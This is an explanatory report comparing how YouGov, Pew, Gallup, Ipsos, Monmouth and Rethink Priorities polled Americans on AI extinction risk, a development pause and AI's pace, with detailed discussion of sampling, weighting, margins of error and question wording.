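# YouGov's polls on AI risk compared with Pew, Gallup, Ipsos, Monmouth and Rethink Priorities

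## Who asked Americans about AI, and how

Polls on AI risk ask people what harm they expect from artificial intelligence, including human extinction, and what they want governments and companies to do about it. American pollsters asked such questions only occasionally before 2023. Monmouth University included a few in a 2015 survey, one of them taken from a 1987 poll. Pollsters began asking them regularly in early 2023, when ChatGPT was new and more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing certain large AI systems. The polling company YouGov ran two surveys that April. Pew Research Center, Gallup, Ipsos, Monmouth and the research group Rethink Priorities have also published polls on the subject.

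The pollsters' results often differ widely. In January 2023, 9% of Monmouth's respondents expected AI to do more good than harm. Three months later, 48% of Rethink Priorities' respondents did. Opinion rarely changes that much in three months, so differences in method probably explain much of the gap.

### Six pollsters

YouGov, a British company that has polled Americans since 2006, uses an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to take online surveys. Any adult living in the United States can join, according to YouGov's *Methodology*, but YouGov decides whom to invite to each survey. It picks them by sample matching. First it draws a random "target sample" from a trusted source; for one of its April 2023 polls this was the American Community Survey, a very large Census Bureau survey. For each person in the target sample, YouGov then finds one or more panel members with similar traits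 to survey instead, using variables from consumer and voter databases, according to a YouGov note published by Imagining the Digital Future (2026), a research centre at Elon University. Finally, YouGov weights the answers, counting some people more and others less, so that the sample resembles the population on traits such as age, race, education and past vote.

Pew uses a probability panel, the American Trends Panel, whose members it recruits by randomly selecting postal addresses, a slow process. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) reported that for one annual recruitment, Pew wrote to 13,500 addresses and heard back from about 4,000 people. Pew invited only a quarter of them, to avoid filling the panel with survey enthusiasts, and 933 joined. Pew Research Center (2026) put its latest AI questions to 3,488 adults in June 2026, mostly online and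 partly by telephone.

Gallup also has a probability panel, the Gallup Panel, and has used it for AI surveys with Bentley University and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank concerned with technological competition. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports the SCSP survey. Ipsos owns a probability panel, KnowledgePanel, but also draws online samples from opt-in sources, so readers have to check the method note of each "Ipsos" or "Reuters/Ipsos" poll to know which kind of sample it used.

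Monmouth University interviewed 805 adults by telephone in January 2023, 281 on landlines and 524 on mobile phones. Of the phone numbers, 569 came from random dialling, 152 came from a list, and 84 belonged to people who had taken part in earlier Monmouth polls.

Rethink Priorities went to Prolific, an online pool of people who take paid studies. It sampled 2,523 adults in April 2023 and kept the 2,444 who consented, answered the questions and passed attention checks. Prolific's members do not mirror the country, so Rethink Priorities projected their answers onto it with multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), which works like this:

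1. A regression model estimates how each answer varies with age, sex, race, income, education, party, state, and the state's Republican vote share in 2020. "Multilevel" means that where a group has few respondents, the model leans on the pattern in the rest of the sample.
2. The analyst divides the population into cells, each a combination of those traits (say, Black women over 65 with a degree, a middling income and Democratic sympathies, living in Georgia), and the model predicts the share giving each answer in every cell.
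3. The analyst averages the predictions, counting each cell by its number of people in the real population: estimate = Σ(Nⱼ × pⱼ) / ΣNⱼ, where Nⱼ is the size of cell j and pⱼ the predicted share.

Suppose that 60% of a sample is under 45, against 45% of the population, and that 40% of the younger group and 60% of the older group favour some policy. The raw result is 48%, and poststratification moves it to 51%. The technique cannot correct for differences within cells. If older women on Prolific think differently about AI from other older women, the error remains. Rethink Priorities checked one such difference by weighting for how often people use the internet, which hardly changed its estimates. Infrequent users tended to be more concerned about AI, so a heavily online sample would, if anything, understate concern.

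| Organisation | Sample source | Mode | Usual sample size | AI question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Own opt-in panel, matched and weighted | Online | 1,000–2,000 | Concern that AI will end the human race; a pause; regulation |
| Pew Research Center | American Trends Panel (probability) | Mostly online, some phone | 3,488 in June 2026 | More excited or more concerned about AI in daily life |
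| Gallup | Gallup Panel (probability) | Online | Several thousand | Harm or good (Bentley); safety rules or speed (SCSP) |
| Ipsos | KnowledgePanel (probability) or opt-in sources | Online | 1,000 to several thousand | Threat from AI to humanity's future (Reuters) |
| Monmouth University | Telephone numbers, mostly random | Live phone | 805 in January 2023 | Worry about a threat to human existence; harm or good |
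| Rethink Priorities | Prolific, projected with MRP | Online | 2,444 in April 2023 | Likelihood of extinction within 10 and 50 years; a pause; regulation |

### Who words a YouGov question

Several kinds of poll carry the YouGov name. The company's editorial staff write and publish some of them, including the AI polls of April 2023 and spring 2026. YouGov discloses the dates, sample size, weighting and margin of error for these staff-written polls.

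YouGov also runs polls with news organisations, including The Economist, CBS News and Yahoo. These are joint projects, and each newsroom has its own stories to report and a say in what to ask. Advocacy groups are clients, so they choose the subject and YouGov fits the survey to their needs. YouGov says it aims for neutral questionnaires, but its method page has no general rule on who drafts the final wording for a partner or client. The page does say that clients decide whether and how to release their results, so an advocacy group can commission several polls and release only the one it likes. The sampling in such a poll is no worse, but the question deserves a closer reading.

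### Margin of error

The margin of error is the range around a result that random sampling alone would produce 95 times in 100. For a simple random sample of n people and an answer near 50%, it equals 1.96 × √(0.25/n). YouGov (2026) questioned 1,099 adult citizens about AI from 31 March to 2 April. For a sample of that size, the formula gives 3.0 percentage points.

YouGov published a margin of error of 3.8 percentage points. A simple random sample of 1,099 people would have a margin of about 3.0, but YouGov weighted its respondents unequally, which makes results less precise. The weights ranged from 0.051 to 5.017, so one person could count nearly a hundred times as much as another. When weights average one, they multiply the variance by roughly 1 plus the square of their standard deviation. The standard deviation here was 0.809, so the variance grew by a factor of about 1.65 and the margin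 by the square root of that, about 1.29. The 1,099 interviews were therefore about as precise as 660 from a simple random sample.

Monmouth's published margin of error of 5.7 points means that its 805 interviews were about as precise as a simple random sample of 300. Pew's margin of 1.8 points corresponds to a sample of roughly 3,000. So a probability sample can be less precise than an opt-in one, even if it is less open to bias.

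The margin of error for a difference between two polls is larger than either poll's own margin. It is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, so a YouGov figure and a Monmouth figure can differ by almost 7 points by chance alone. Subgroups also have larger margins than the full sample. The margin for the 282 respondents under 30 in YouGov's 2026 poll is about 7.5 points, if their weights vary as much as everyone else's.

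As YouGov warns, the margin of error leaves out bias from question wording and from who is willing to take surveys, and weighting cannot correct for traits outside the weighting scheme. For an opt-in panel, the margin also depends on assuming that, after matching and weighting, panel members answer as randomly chosen people would.

### Answer options and question order

YouGov shows "not sure" as an answer on screen, while Monmouth's interviewers recorded "don't know" only when a respondent volunteered it. On their closely related extinction questions, 18% of YouGov's 2026 respondents chose "not sure", while Monmouth's "don't know" rounded to 0%. People who might have chosen "not sure" online had to give another answer on the telephone, or felt they had to.

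Offering a middle option has a similar effect. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 37% chose "equally both". A poll without that option would have divided those people between the two sides, but Pew's numbers don't show in what proportion.

One remedy is to compare percentages only among those with an opinion, calculated as A / (A + B), where A and B are the percentages on each side. Jobs make a good test, since YouGov and Pew asked about them within three months of each other. In YouGov's 2026 poll, 64% thought that AI would decrease the number of jobs in the country and 7% that it would increase it. Pew found 71% expecting fewer jobs over 20 years and 5% expecting more. Among those with an opinion, the figures for fewer jobs are 90% and 93%, which reduces the gap between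 the polls from 7 points to 3. But this measure treats the undecided as if they would split like everyone else, and when one side is tiny, the result for the other is near 100% almost regardless of that other side's size.

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement because one is asked to agree with it. It inflates agreement on agree/disagree questions, especially among people who have no view or find the question confusing. Asking "how concerned, if at all, are you" avoids that format but still presents respondents with a danger to be concerned about.

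An order effect is a change in answers caused by earlier questions. YouGov's 2026 extinction question is the thirtieth and last in the published results, and it comes after each respondent has rated their concern about ten possible consequences of AI, such as crime and social bias. YouGov also left 55 questions unreported, so outsiders can't tell everything that was asked before it. An earlier test is somewhat reassuring. After readers criticised its first April 2023 poll for mentioning "profound risks" before the extinction question, YouGov ran a second poll with the order changed, and the level of concern stayed the same. But the second poll also made several other changes, including a new list of rival threats, so effects in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

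### False answers in opt-in samples

Opt-in panels pay people a little for each survey. Undark reported that a short YouGov survey earns 500 to 1,000 points and that a $15 gift card costs 25,000. That gives some people a reason to click through as fast as they can, or to invent an identity that qualifies them for more surveys. Survey researchers call people who do this bogus respondents.

Pew Research Center has studied opt-in samples for years. Its *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls from Bogus Respondents* (2020) compared more than 60,000 interviews from six online sources. According to Undark, Pew classed 4% to 7% of opt-in respondents as bogus, against 1% in the samples recruited by address. In 2021, Pew tested accuracy for *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*. It gave the same questionnaire to 29,937 adults, about 5,000 from each of three opt-in samples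 and three probability panels, and compared their answers with 28 benchmarks from government data. The opt-in samples were off by an average of 5.8 percentage points and the probability panels by 2.6.

Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* found that the average error in opt-in samples was 11.2 points for adults aged 18 to 29 but only 2.6 for those 65 and over. Among opt-in respondents who gave an age under 30, 15% answered "yes" to at least 10 of 16 yes/no questions, compared with 1% on the probability panels. Almost no one could honestly report that combination. Pew's researchers suspect that people who answer falsely also claim to be young, not that young people lie more.

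The newest study, *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026), found that bogus respondents are still a problem. It analysed 11,114 opt-in interviews from November 2024 that included four trap questions. Ten percent of respondents said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social media platform Pew had made up. Eighteen percent failed at least one trap question. Respondents also favoured answers near the top of the list, by 7 points on average and by 11 among those under 30. Removing everyone who failed a trap question reduced the 7-point average to 3.

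It is less clear how far this applies to YouGov, which runs its own panel. Mercer's sample came from Lucid Marketplace, an exchange that pools respondents from many suppliers. YouGov's *How we ensure our samples reflect the real world* presents owning the panel as a safeguard because it lets the company control whom it recruits, verifies and invites. Ownership may help, but in the 2021 benchmark test, for which Pew masked the suppliers' names, the sample from a single panel missed by 6.1 points, hardly better than the marketplace sample's 6.4.

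Only one question allows a direct comparison of YouGov with Pew. In December 2023 an Economist/YouGov poll found that 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* reports that Pew repeated the question word for word with 5,140 members of its own panel in January 2024 and got 3%. Douglas Rivers, YouGov's chief scientist, told Undark that the survey team had relaxed its checks on people under 30 to get enough of them and should have excluded about half of that group. He said YouGov had since tightened its controls. YouGov's first AI polls date from before that correction, so their finding that adults under 30 were twice as concerned about extinction as those over 65 calls for caution. The gap was gone in the 2026 poll, which adds to the doubt, though three years of news about AI could also have closed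 it.

Rivers nonetheless defends the method. He argued that a good response rate for a random poll is now about 2%, and that "sprinkling a little bit of randomness" at the start does not turn the few who answer into a probability sample. Pollsters who relied on random selection underestimated support for Donald Trump in 2016 and 2020, while YouGov's election record is among the better ones. Pew's Dimock (2026) grants in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* that some opt-in pollsters have decent track records, though their methods are often too opaque to show why. In Pew's benchmark test, all three probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, a sign that they include too many politically engaged people.

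YouGov's election record is weaker evidence of its accuracy on AI. It can weight its sample to the last presidential vote, which predicts the next vote very well but opinions on AI much less well, and no official count will ever show what share of Americans worries about extinction. The size of the reported share matters more, because bogus answers inflate small shares proportionally more than large ones. Suppose that 7% of a sample is bogus and all of them pick the alarming answer. A true 3% then becomes 10%, while a true 45% becomes 49%. Most of the disputed AI results are closer to the larger share, and false answers on that scale cannot produce gaps of tens of points between national totals.

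## Concern about extinction, belief that it is likely, and everyday worry

Polls about AI and human extinction measure at least three different things. Some measure concern, or whether the possibility troubles people. Others measure belief, or how likely people think it is. A few measure how much people worry about AI in daily life, or how it ranks among their other problems. The same person can answer these questions differently. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% may still be very concerned, because everyone would die. Someone who expects extinction in the distant future may never think about it. The published shares range from 4% to 73%, largely because pollsters have measured different things.

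### YouGov's question, 2023 to 2026

YouGov asks people how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". They can answer very, somewhat, not very or not at all concerned, or not sure. YouGov asked 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and 1,989 adults that November (YouGov, 2023). YouGov (2025) reported two more results. The April 2026 figure comes from YouGov's *AI* (2026), the survey of 1,099 citizens discussed earlier.

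| YouGov poll | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% |
| December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 45% |

Most of these polls have a margin of error of about 4 points, so a difference between two of them has a margin of about 5.5 points. The fall to 36% is larger than that, and a second poll found almost the same low figure three months later, so an unusual sample is unlikely to explain it. The recovery between March and June 2025 was 6 points, only just outside the margin, but the April 2026 result supports it. Concern ended the three years within a point of where it began, although AI improved enormously over that time.

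In the second April 2023 poll, YouGov changed the order of the questions and added a filter. It first asked how likely AI was to end humanity, then asked about concern only among people who had not answered "impossible", which 10% did. Of all the citizens in the sample, 46% were still concerned. This addresses one suspicion, that the original poll took the danger for granted and so drew concern from people who would have rejected the idea if given the chance. If there had been many such people, the filter would have removed them and the figure would have dropped. Another company, Conjointly, asked the same question and got similar results.

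### Concern about other threats

The second poll also asked about eight other ways humanity could end, and AI ranked fifth of the nine. Two-thirds of citizens were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons, and the same share were concerned about world war. A pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%) also ranked above AI. An act of God (42%), an asteroid (37%), a global inability to have children (31%) and an alien invasion (25%) ranked below it.

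A quarter of respondents were concerned that aliens will wipe out humanity, so some people must be willing to express concern about nearly any catastrophe a pollster names. One in ten were concerned about all nine catastrophes in the poll, and the 46% who were concerned about AI includes these people. Subtracting the 25% who were concerned about aliens would go too far, since many of them may have separate reasons to be concerned about AI. The 10% who were concerned about everything are a better guess at how many people express concern indiscriminately, and subtracting them leaves 36% who were concerned about AI but not about every catastrophe.

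The gaps between threats are wider when people have to choose among them. For YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 citizens picked up to three causes as the most likely to lead to human extinction. Nuclear war was picked by 55%, robots or AI by 16%, and an alien invasion by 2%. Eight times as many people picked AI as aliens, compared with less than twice as many when YouGov asked about concern. AI again ranked fifth, this time out of eleven named causes.

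Rethink Priorities had found in April 2023 that only 4% named AI as the single most likely cause of extinction. YouGov's figure of 16% is higher partly because its respondents could choose up to three causes. Those who named any cause chose 2.3 on average, and AI received about 8% of all choices. The polls also differed in their dates and lists of threats, so little of the gap is left unexplained.

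Before presenting its 2023 list of possible causes, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race in general. 43% were at least somewhat concerned, fewer than were concerned about AI causing it and far fewer than were concerned about nuclear weapons doing so. YouGov called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more probable than a broader one that includes it. Extinction caused by AI cannot be more probable than extinction from all causes combined.

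People can consistently be more concerned about a specific cause of human extinction than about extinction in general, because concern is not a probability. "The end of the human race" may bring to mind the death of the sun billions of years from now. Governments could start a nuclear war next week and could also prevent one, which is a good reason to be more concerned about it.

The fallacy, if present, would appear in the answers about likelihood. In the same poll, 51% thought humanity at least somewhat likely to end within a thousand years, and 44% thought AI at least somewhat likely to end it, which is consistent. The 70% who thought this of nuclear weapons are a better candidate for the fallacy, although that question had no deadline and the one about humanity ending did.

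In YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), a survey of 2,177 citizens in February and March, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. A month later, 45% told YouGov they were concerned that AI specifically would do so. The 4-point difference is within the margin of error, so it is no evidence that naming AI makes people more concerned.

### Monmouth and Reuters/Ipsos

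Monmouth found more concern than YouGov. In January 2023, 55% of Monmouth's respondents were worried that AI could pose a threat to the existence of the human race, and 44% were not. In YouGov's first poll, three months later, 46% were concerned, 40% were not and 13% were unsure. Among those with an opinion, 56% were worried in Monmouth's poll and 53% were concerned in YouGov's. So most of the 9-point gap comes from YouGov's "not sure" option, and the remaining 3 points are within Monmouth's 5.7-point margin of error.

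The agreement is a little surprising. Monmouth asked about a threat to human existence, which is weaker than the end of the human race because a threat may come to nothing. Other things being equal, Monmouth's question should have produced more worry. Either it did so by only a few points, or some other difference between the two polls offset the effect.

Removing undecided respondents has the opposite effect on the comparison with Reuters/Ipsos. In May 2023, 61% of Reuters/Ipsos respondents agreed that AI poses risks to humanity, 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure. That 61% is 15 points above YouGov's published figure. Among respondents with an opinion, the gap widens to 20 points, with 73% for Reuters/Ipsos and 53% for YouGov. The share of undecided respondents was similar in both polls, so it can't explain the gap.

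The question itself probably explains the 20-point gap. Reuters/Ipsos asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, a format that encourages agreement whatever the statement says. The word "risks" is also broad. Someone could count mass unemployment or a flood of fake videos as a risk to humanity and agree without having extinction in mind. They could also agree without feeling worried. Reuters/Ipsos did not test a second wording on part of its sample, so the data can't separate the effect of the format from that of the word. Either way, the 61% is a poor measure of how many Americans fear extinction.

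### How likely people think it is

The 44% who thought AI at least somewhat likely to end humanity were not given a timeframe. In a Yahoo/YouGov poll in October 2025, 53% thought this likely. Rethink Priorities asked about specific timeframes in April 2023 and got much lower figures. It estimated that 9% of adults thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years.

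In YouGov's second April 2023 poll, only 18% of respondents thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within the next decade from any cause. If respondents were consistent, no more than 18% could have thought AI was that likely to end humanity in the same period. Rethink Priorities' 9% is well below that limit. The deadline therefore probably accounts for most of the 35-point gap between the two pollsters' results. The scales may account for some of the rest, since "moderately likely" sounds like a higher bar than "somewhat likely".

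A newer poll falls between these results. The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026, and 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Registered voters are not the whole adult population, but this is still far below the 45% of citizens who told YouGov two months earlier that they were concerned about extinction. A sizeable group of Americans seems to be concerned about extinction without thinking it likely, which is reasonable given how bad it would be.

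### What "concerned" means in daily life

Rethink Priorities criticised the word "concerned" as ambiguous because it may describe someone who lies awake worrying about AI or someone who merely agrees that extinction would be bad and that the risk should be looked into. When Rethink Priorities asked about worry in daily life, 28% of adults said they worried about AI at least a fair amount.

"Concerned" can describe a mild feeling. When YouGov asked people in April 2026 to select every feeling that described their reaction to advances in AI, 47% chose "concerned" and 54% chose "cautious", but only 23% chose "scared".

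The same survey covered fifteen other possible consequences of AI, with each respondent rating ten of them. All fifteen drew more concern than extinction. The lowest, the reinforcement of social biases, concerned 65% of those who rated it, while deepfakes and the loss of privacy each concerned 81%. The gap is wider in the share who were very concerned, which was 18% for extinction and 63% for deepfakes. The high numbers for everything else suggest that people readily answer "somewhat concerned", and that "very concerned" is a better sign of a worry that matters to them.

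So far, concern about AI also has little to do with whether voters make it a political priority. In The Argument's poll, 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, while more than four times as many thought it likely to cause extinction. In a conversation the magazine published, Kobe Yank-Jacobs asked what would make the public care more about AI and feared it would take a crisis.

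### Age and politics

YouGov's 2023 polls and Monmouth's found opposite age patterns. In YouGov's second poll, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. Monmouth found that older people were more worried, but this is weak evidence because its whole sample was only about as precise as 300 random interviews. If the sample were split into three equal age groups, each would be about as precise as 100 random interviews, and the difference between two groups would have a margin of error of about 14 points.

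YouGov's age gap was far larger than chance could explain. A rough calculation suggests that false answers, which are most common among people who claim to be under 30, can't explain all of it either. If young people were really no more concerned than the old, 43% of them would have had to give false, alarmed answers to turn 30% into 60%. The same people would have raised concern about nuclear weapons among the young from around 66% to around 81%, but YouGov found no age difference on nuclear weapons or world war.

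Young adults were also more concerned about asteroids, alien invasion and the end of humanity in general (62% of those under 30 and 29% of those 65 and over), so the age gap was not specific to AI. AI use may also have played some part. Among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them, while both groups were about equally concerned about nuclear weapons.

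By April 2026 the age gap in concern had closed. Concern stood at 43% among people under 30, 43% among those aged 30 to 44, 48% among those aged 45 to 64, and 44% among those 65 and over. Some of the gap may remain in beliefs about how likely AI is to cause extinction. In August 2025, 21% of adults under 30 put AI among the three most likely causes, compared with 11% of those 65 and over.

The political gap in concern has widened. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while concern among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

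The split by party is smaller. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 52% of Democrats were concerned, compared with 48% of Republicans and 38% of independents. In August 2025, 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans named AI as a probable cause of extinction. That difference has more to do with climate change, which 56% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans chose, leaving Democrats with fewer choices for anything else. The widest party gap is on a question about AI risks in general. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called those risks very serious in an Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September 2026.

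### Did the September 2026 warnings raise concern?

In the second week of September 2026, a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay calling on the leading US companies to work together to slow AI development, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed it. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) described these events alongside a new poll for Politico.

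The firm Public First conducted that poll online with 2,064 adults on 13–15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, a total of 63%. A further 22% saw a very small risk or none. Harris voters were more likely than Trump voters to see at least a moderate risk (70% to 60%), but equal shares of each chose "almost certain".

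Other September polls found widespread worry. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on 18 September that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25% were not. Of all respondents, 38% were very concerned, about twice YouGov's share in April.

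Among those with an opinion, Politico's and Quinnipiac's results both come to 74%, against 54% in YouGov's April poll. The 20-point gap is not good evidence that the warnings had an effect, because Politico's and Quinnipiac's questions are easier to say yes to. People may call a chance of a few percent a "moderate" risk, so Politico's figure includes some who think extinction is unlikely. Quinnipiac asked what future systems "could potentially" do, while YouGov asked what AI "will" do. Reuters/Ipsos got 73% among those with an opinion when it asked about risks to humanity in May 2023, which suggests that the level of concern in September was not new.

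Monmouth's poll is a better match for Quinnipiac's, since both asked how worried or concerned people were about a threat to human existence and almost everyone gave an answer. Among those with an opinion, the share who were worried or concerned rose from 56% in January 2023 to 74% in September 2026. The rise is too large to be chance, though the word "potentially" may account for part of it. Concern about AI, at least as a threat, has therefore probably grown since early 2023.

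It is harder to tell whether concern grew in September. YouGov described concerns as "rising quickly" in its headline about the Economist poll. But Quinnipiac asked a broader question in March, before the warnings, and again in September, after them, and the answers hardly changed. In September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

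## Support for a pause and for slower development

Many Americans who worry about AI also want it to develop more slowly, but the share depends on what the pollster asks. Some polls ask about a six-month pause, others whether development should slow down, and others only whether AI is moving too fast. Headlines often merge the results, but someone may think AI is moving too fast and still oppose a pause, perhaps because they expect China to ignore it.

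### YouGov's pause polls

YouGov first asked about a pause on 3 April 2023, in the same poll of 20,810 adults that produced its first figure on extinction. It told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter asking researchers worldwide to stop developing "certain large-scale AI systems" for at least six months, because of "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked whether they would support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Of the respondents, 69% strongly or somewhat supported a pause and 13% opposed it.

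This wording mentioned many supporters of a pause and no opponents, so YouGov tested whether it had inflated support. In its second poll, on 7–11 April, it randomly assigned 1,000 citizens to read the original, only the final question with no mention of the letter, or the original plus a reply from critics, who said that the letter overstated the risks and threatened research that could bring "enormous social and economic benefits". Support was 61% for the original, 57% without the letter and 60% with the critics' reply.

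YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, which is slightly stronger than the data support. The largest gap between versions was 4 points. With about 333 people per version, two results have to differ by about 7.5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, or by 10 or 11 if the weights varied as much as in YouGov's 2026 polls. The test therefore gives no evidence that wording mattered and rules out a gap of 15 points, but it could easily have missed one of 5 or 6. All three groups had also just answered questions about AI ending the human race, so even those who never read about the letter had the danger in mind.

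Support for the original wording differed more between the two polls, falling from 69% on 3 April to 61% about a week later, while opposition rose from 13% to 19%. Chance probably can't explain the 8-point drop, since the first poll was so large that nearly all the sampling error comes from the second. YouGov noted that the first poll came shortly after the letter, but the second began only four days later. The second poll also covered citizens instead of all adults, and it asked about the pause after asking about eight other ways humanity could end, which may have made AI seem less urgent. Concern about extinction from AI was the same in both polls.

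### Rethink Priorities' replication

Later that month, Rethink Priorities asked its Prolific sample its own version of the question, reported in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023). It attributed the letter to "some" technology leaders, instead of more than 1,000 as in YouGov's version, to reduce demand effects, which occur when respondents give the answer they think the pollster wants. Unlike YouGov's, it also briefly described the opposing view of "other technology leaders" and offered a neutral answer. An estimated 51% of adults supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know.

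| Question | Support | Oppose | No side taken | Support among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April: letter from over 1,000 leaders | 69% | 13% | 18% | 84% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April: no letter, no arguments | 57% | 22% | 21% | 72% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April: original wording | 61% | 19% | 20% | 76% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April: letter and critics | 60% | 20% | 20% | 75% |
| Elsey and Moss, April: "some" leaders and "other" leaders | 51% | 25% | 24% | 67% |

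Elsey and Moss date their survey to 14 April, but the version that Rethink Priorities posted on the Effective Altruism Forum gives 14 April in some places and 21 April in others. Both versions put opposition in YouGov's test at 19–23% and support at 58–61%, while YouGov reported 19–22% and 57–61%. Rounding could explain the differences in the percentages, and none of these discrepancies affects the comparison.

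Support was 18 points lower in Rethink Priorities' survey than in YouGov's first poll. It was 8 points lower in YouGov's second poll, which used identical wording, and 1 point lower still when YouGov added the critics' reply. The remaining 9-point gap, between that balanced version and Rethink Priorities' question, is slightly too large to be due to chance alone.

Elsey and Moss suggest that their "somewhat more neutral framing" may explain the lower support. YouGov's test only weakly supports this explanation, since adding critics hardly changed the result. However, YouGov's balanced question set more than 1,000 technology leaders against unnamed critics, while Rethink Priorities' put technology leaders on both sides, which could have made opposition seem more respectable. But YouGov's shortest version, which named no leaders and was about as neutral as a question can be, still got 57%.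 Framing may therefore explain a few of the 9 points, but probably not all of them.

The neutral option explains even less of the gap in support. In Rethink Priorities' survey, 24% took no side, compared with 20% for YouGov's balanced version. Removing these people narrows the gap only from 9 points to 8.

The makeup of the sample may explain some of the remaining difference. YouGov found that frequent users of AI tools were more likely than other Americans to oppose a pause, and much less likely to be unsure. Prolific's members may well have used AI tools more than most people in April 2023, and Rethink Priorities did not adjust for AI use in its population model. This is only a guess, but it fits the higher opposition in the replication.

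Fear of superintelligent machines does not fully explain who supported a pause. Women supported it more than men did, although women were more sceptical that AI would ever exceed human intelligence. Men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose it. The oldest adults were the most supportive, although belief that AI could cause extinction fell with age. Support did not vary by party. Elsey and Moss suggest that respondents may have pictured researchers pausing voluntarily, which would avoid the usual disagreement over government. Expectations of harm mattered more. People who thought AI would clearly do more good than harm were especially likely to oppose a pause.

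Elsey and Moss also warn that questions on such an unfamiliar subject may produce "pseudo-opinions", answers people make up on the spot. A six-month pause on "some kinds" of AI is easy to support, because neither pollster said which kinds, who would enforce it or what it would cost.

### Is AI moving too fast?

Pollsters have asked about the pace of AI more recently. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), based on a survey from 17–23 February, 63% answered "too quickly" and 16% were not sure. In early May, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,549 citizens how they felt about the pace of AI's advance, and 71% said it was too fast. Three weeks later, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,604 citizens whether AI was advancing too quickly or too slowly, and 65% chose "too quickly".

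The AP-NORC Center, a joint project of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults from its probability panel on 24–28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI technology "in the U.S." was developing too quickly.

The last column of the table excludes people who were unsure but includes those who answered "about right", because being satisfied with the current pace is also an opinion.

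| Poll, 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure | Too fast, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| The Economist/YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | Not offered | 71% |
| The Economist/YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
| Labow (AP-NORC), September | 64% | 27% | 8% | About 1% | 65% |

The share of YouGov respondents who said AI was moving "too fast" fell by 6 points in May, probably because YouGov added a "don't know" option, which 12% chose. Among people with an opinion, the share answering "too fast" rose from 71% to 74%, a change well within the margin of error.

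Pew's question and YouGov's later one were worded similarly and offered the same kinds of answer. Their headline results differed by only 2 points, and by 1 point among those with an opinion, even though Pew uses a probability panel and YouGov an opt-in one. The type of panel seems to have made little difference, at least on this subject.

Among people with an opinion, the share who thought AI was developing too quickly was about 10 points lower in AP-NORC's poll than in Pew's and 9 points lower than in YouGov's end-of-May poll, although AP-NORC's overall figure of 64% looks similar to the others. Most of the difference seems to come from Republicans. In AP-NORC's poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. YouGov (2026) found 71% and 66% at the end of May, and 77% and 68% in early May.

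AP-NORC's wording may have contributed, because asking about AI "in the U.S." could lead people to think of competition with other countries, which Republicans are more likely than Democrats to call a high priority. Some Republicans may also have followed President Trump's lead. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story about the poll, reports that he had rejected calls for a slowdown because China might gain an advantage. AP-NORC asked only one version of the question, so its data can't separate these explanations. But the data show no sign that the September warnings about AI made more people think it was moving too fast.

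The polls also differ on age. In YouGov's early May poll, 79% of people 65 and over thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% of those under 30. In AP-NORC's poll, according to Fortune, people under 30 were more concerned than those 60 and over. The different age brackets are unlikely to reverse a 15-point gap, so claims that either the young or the old are more eager to slow AI need more evidence.

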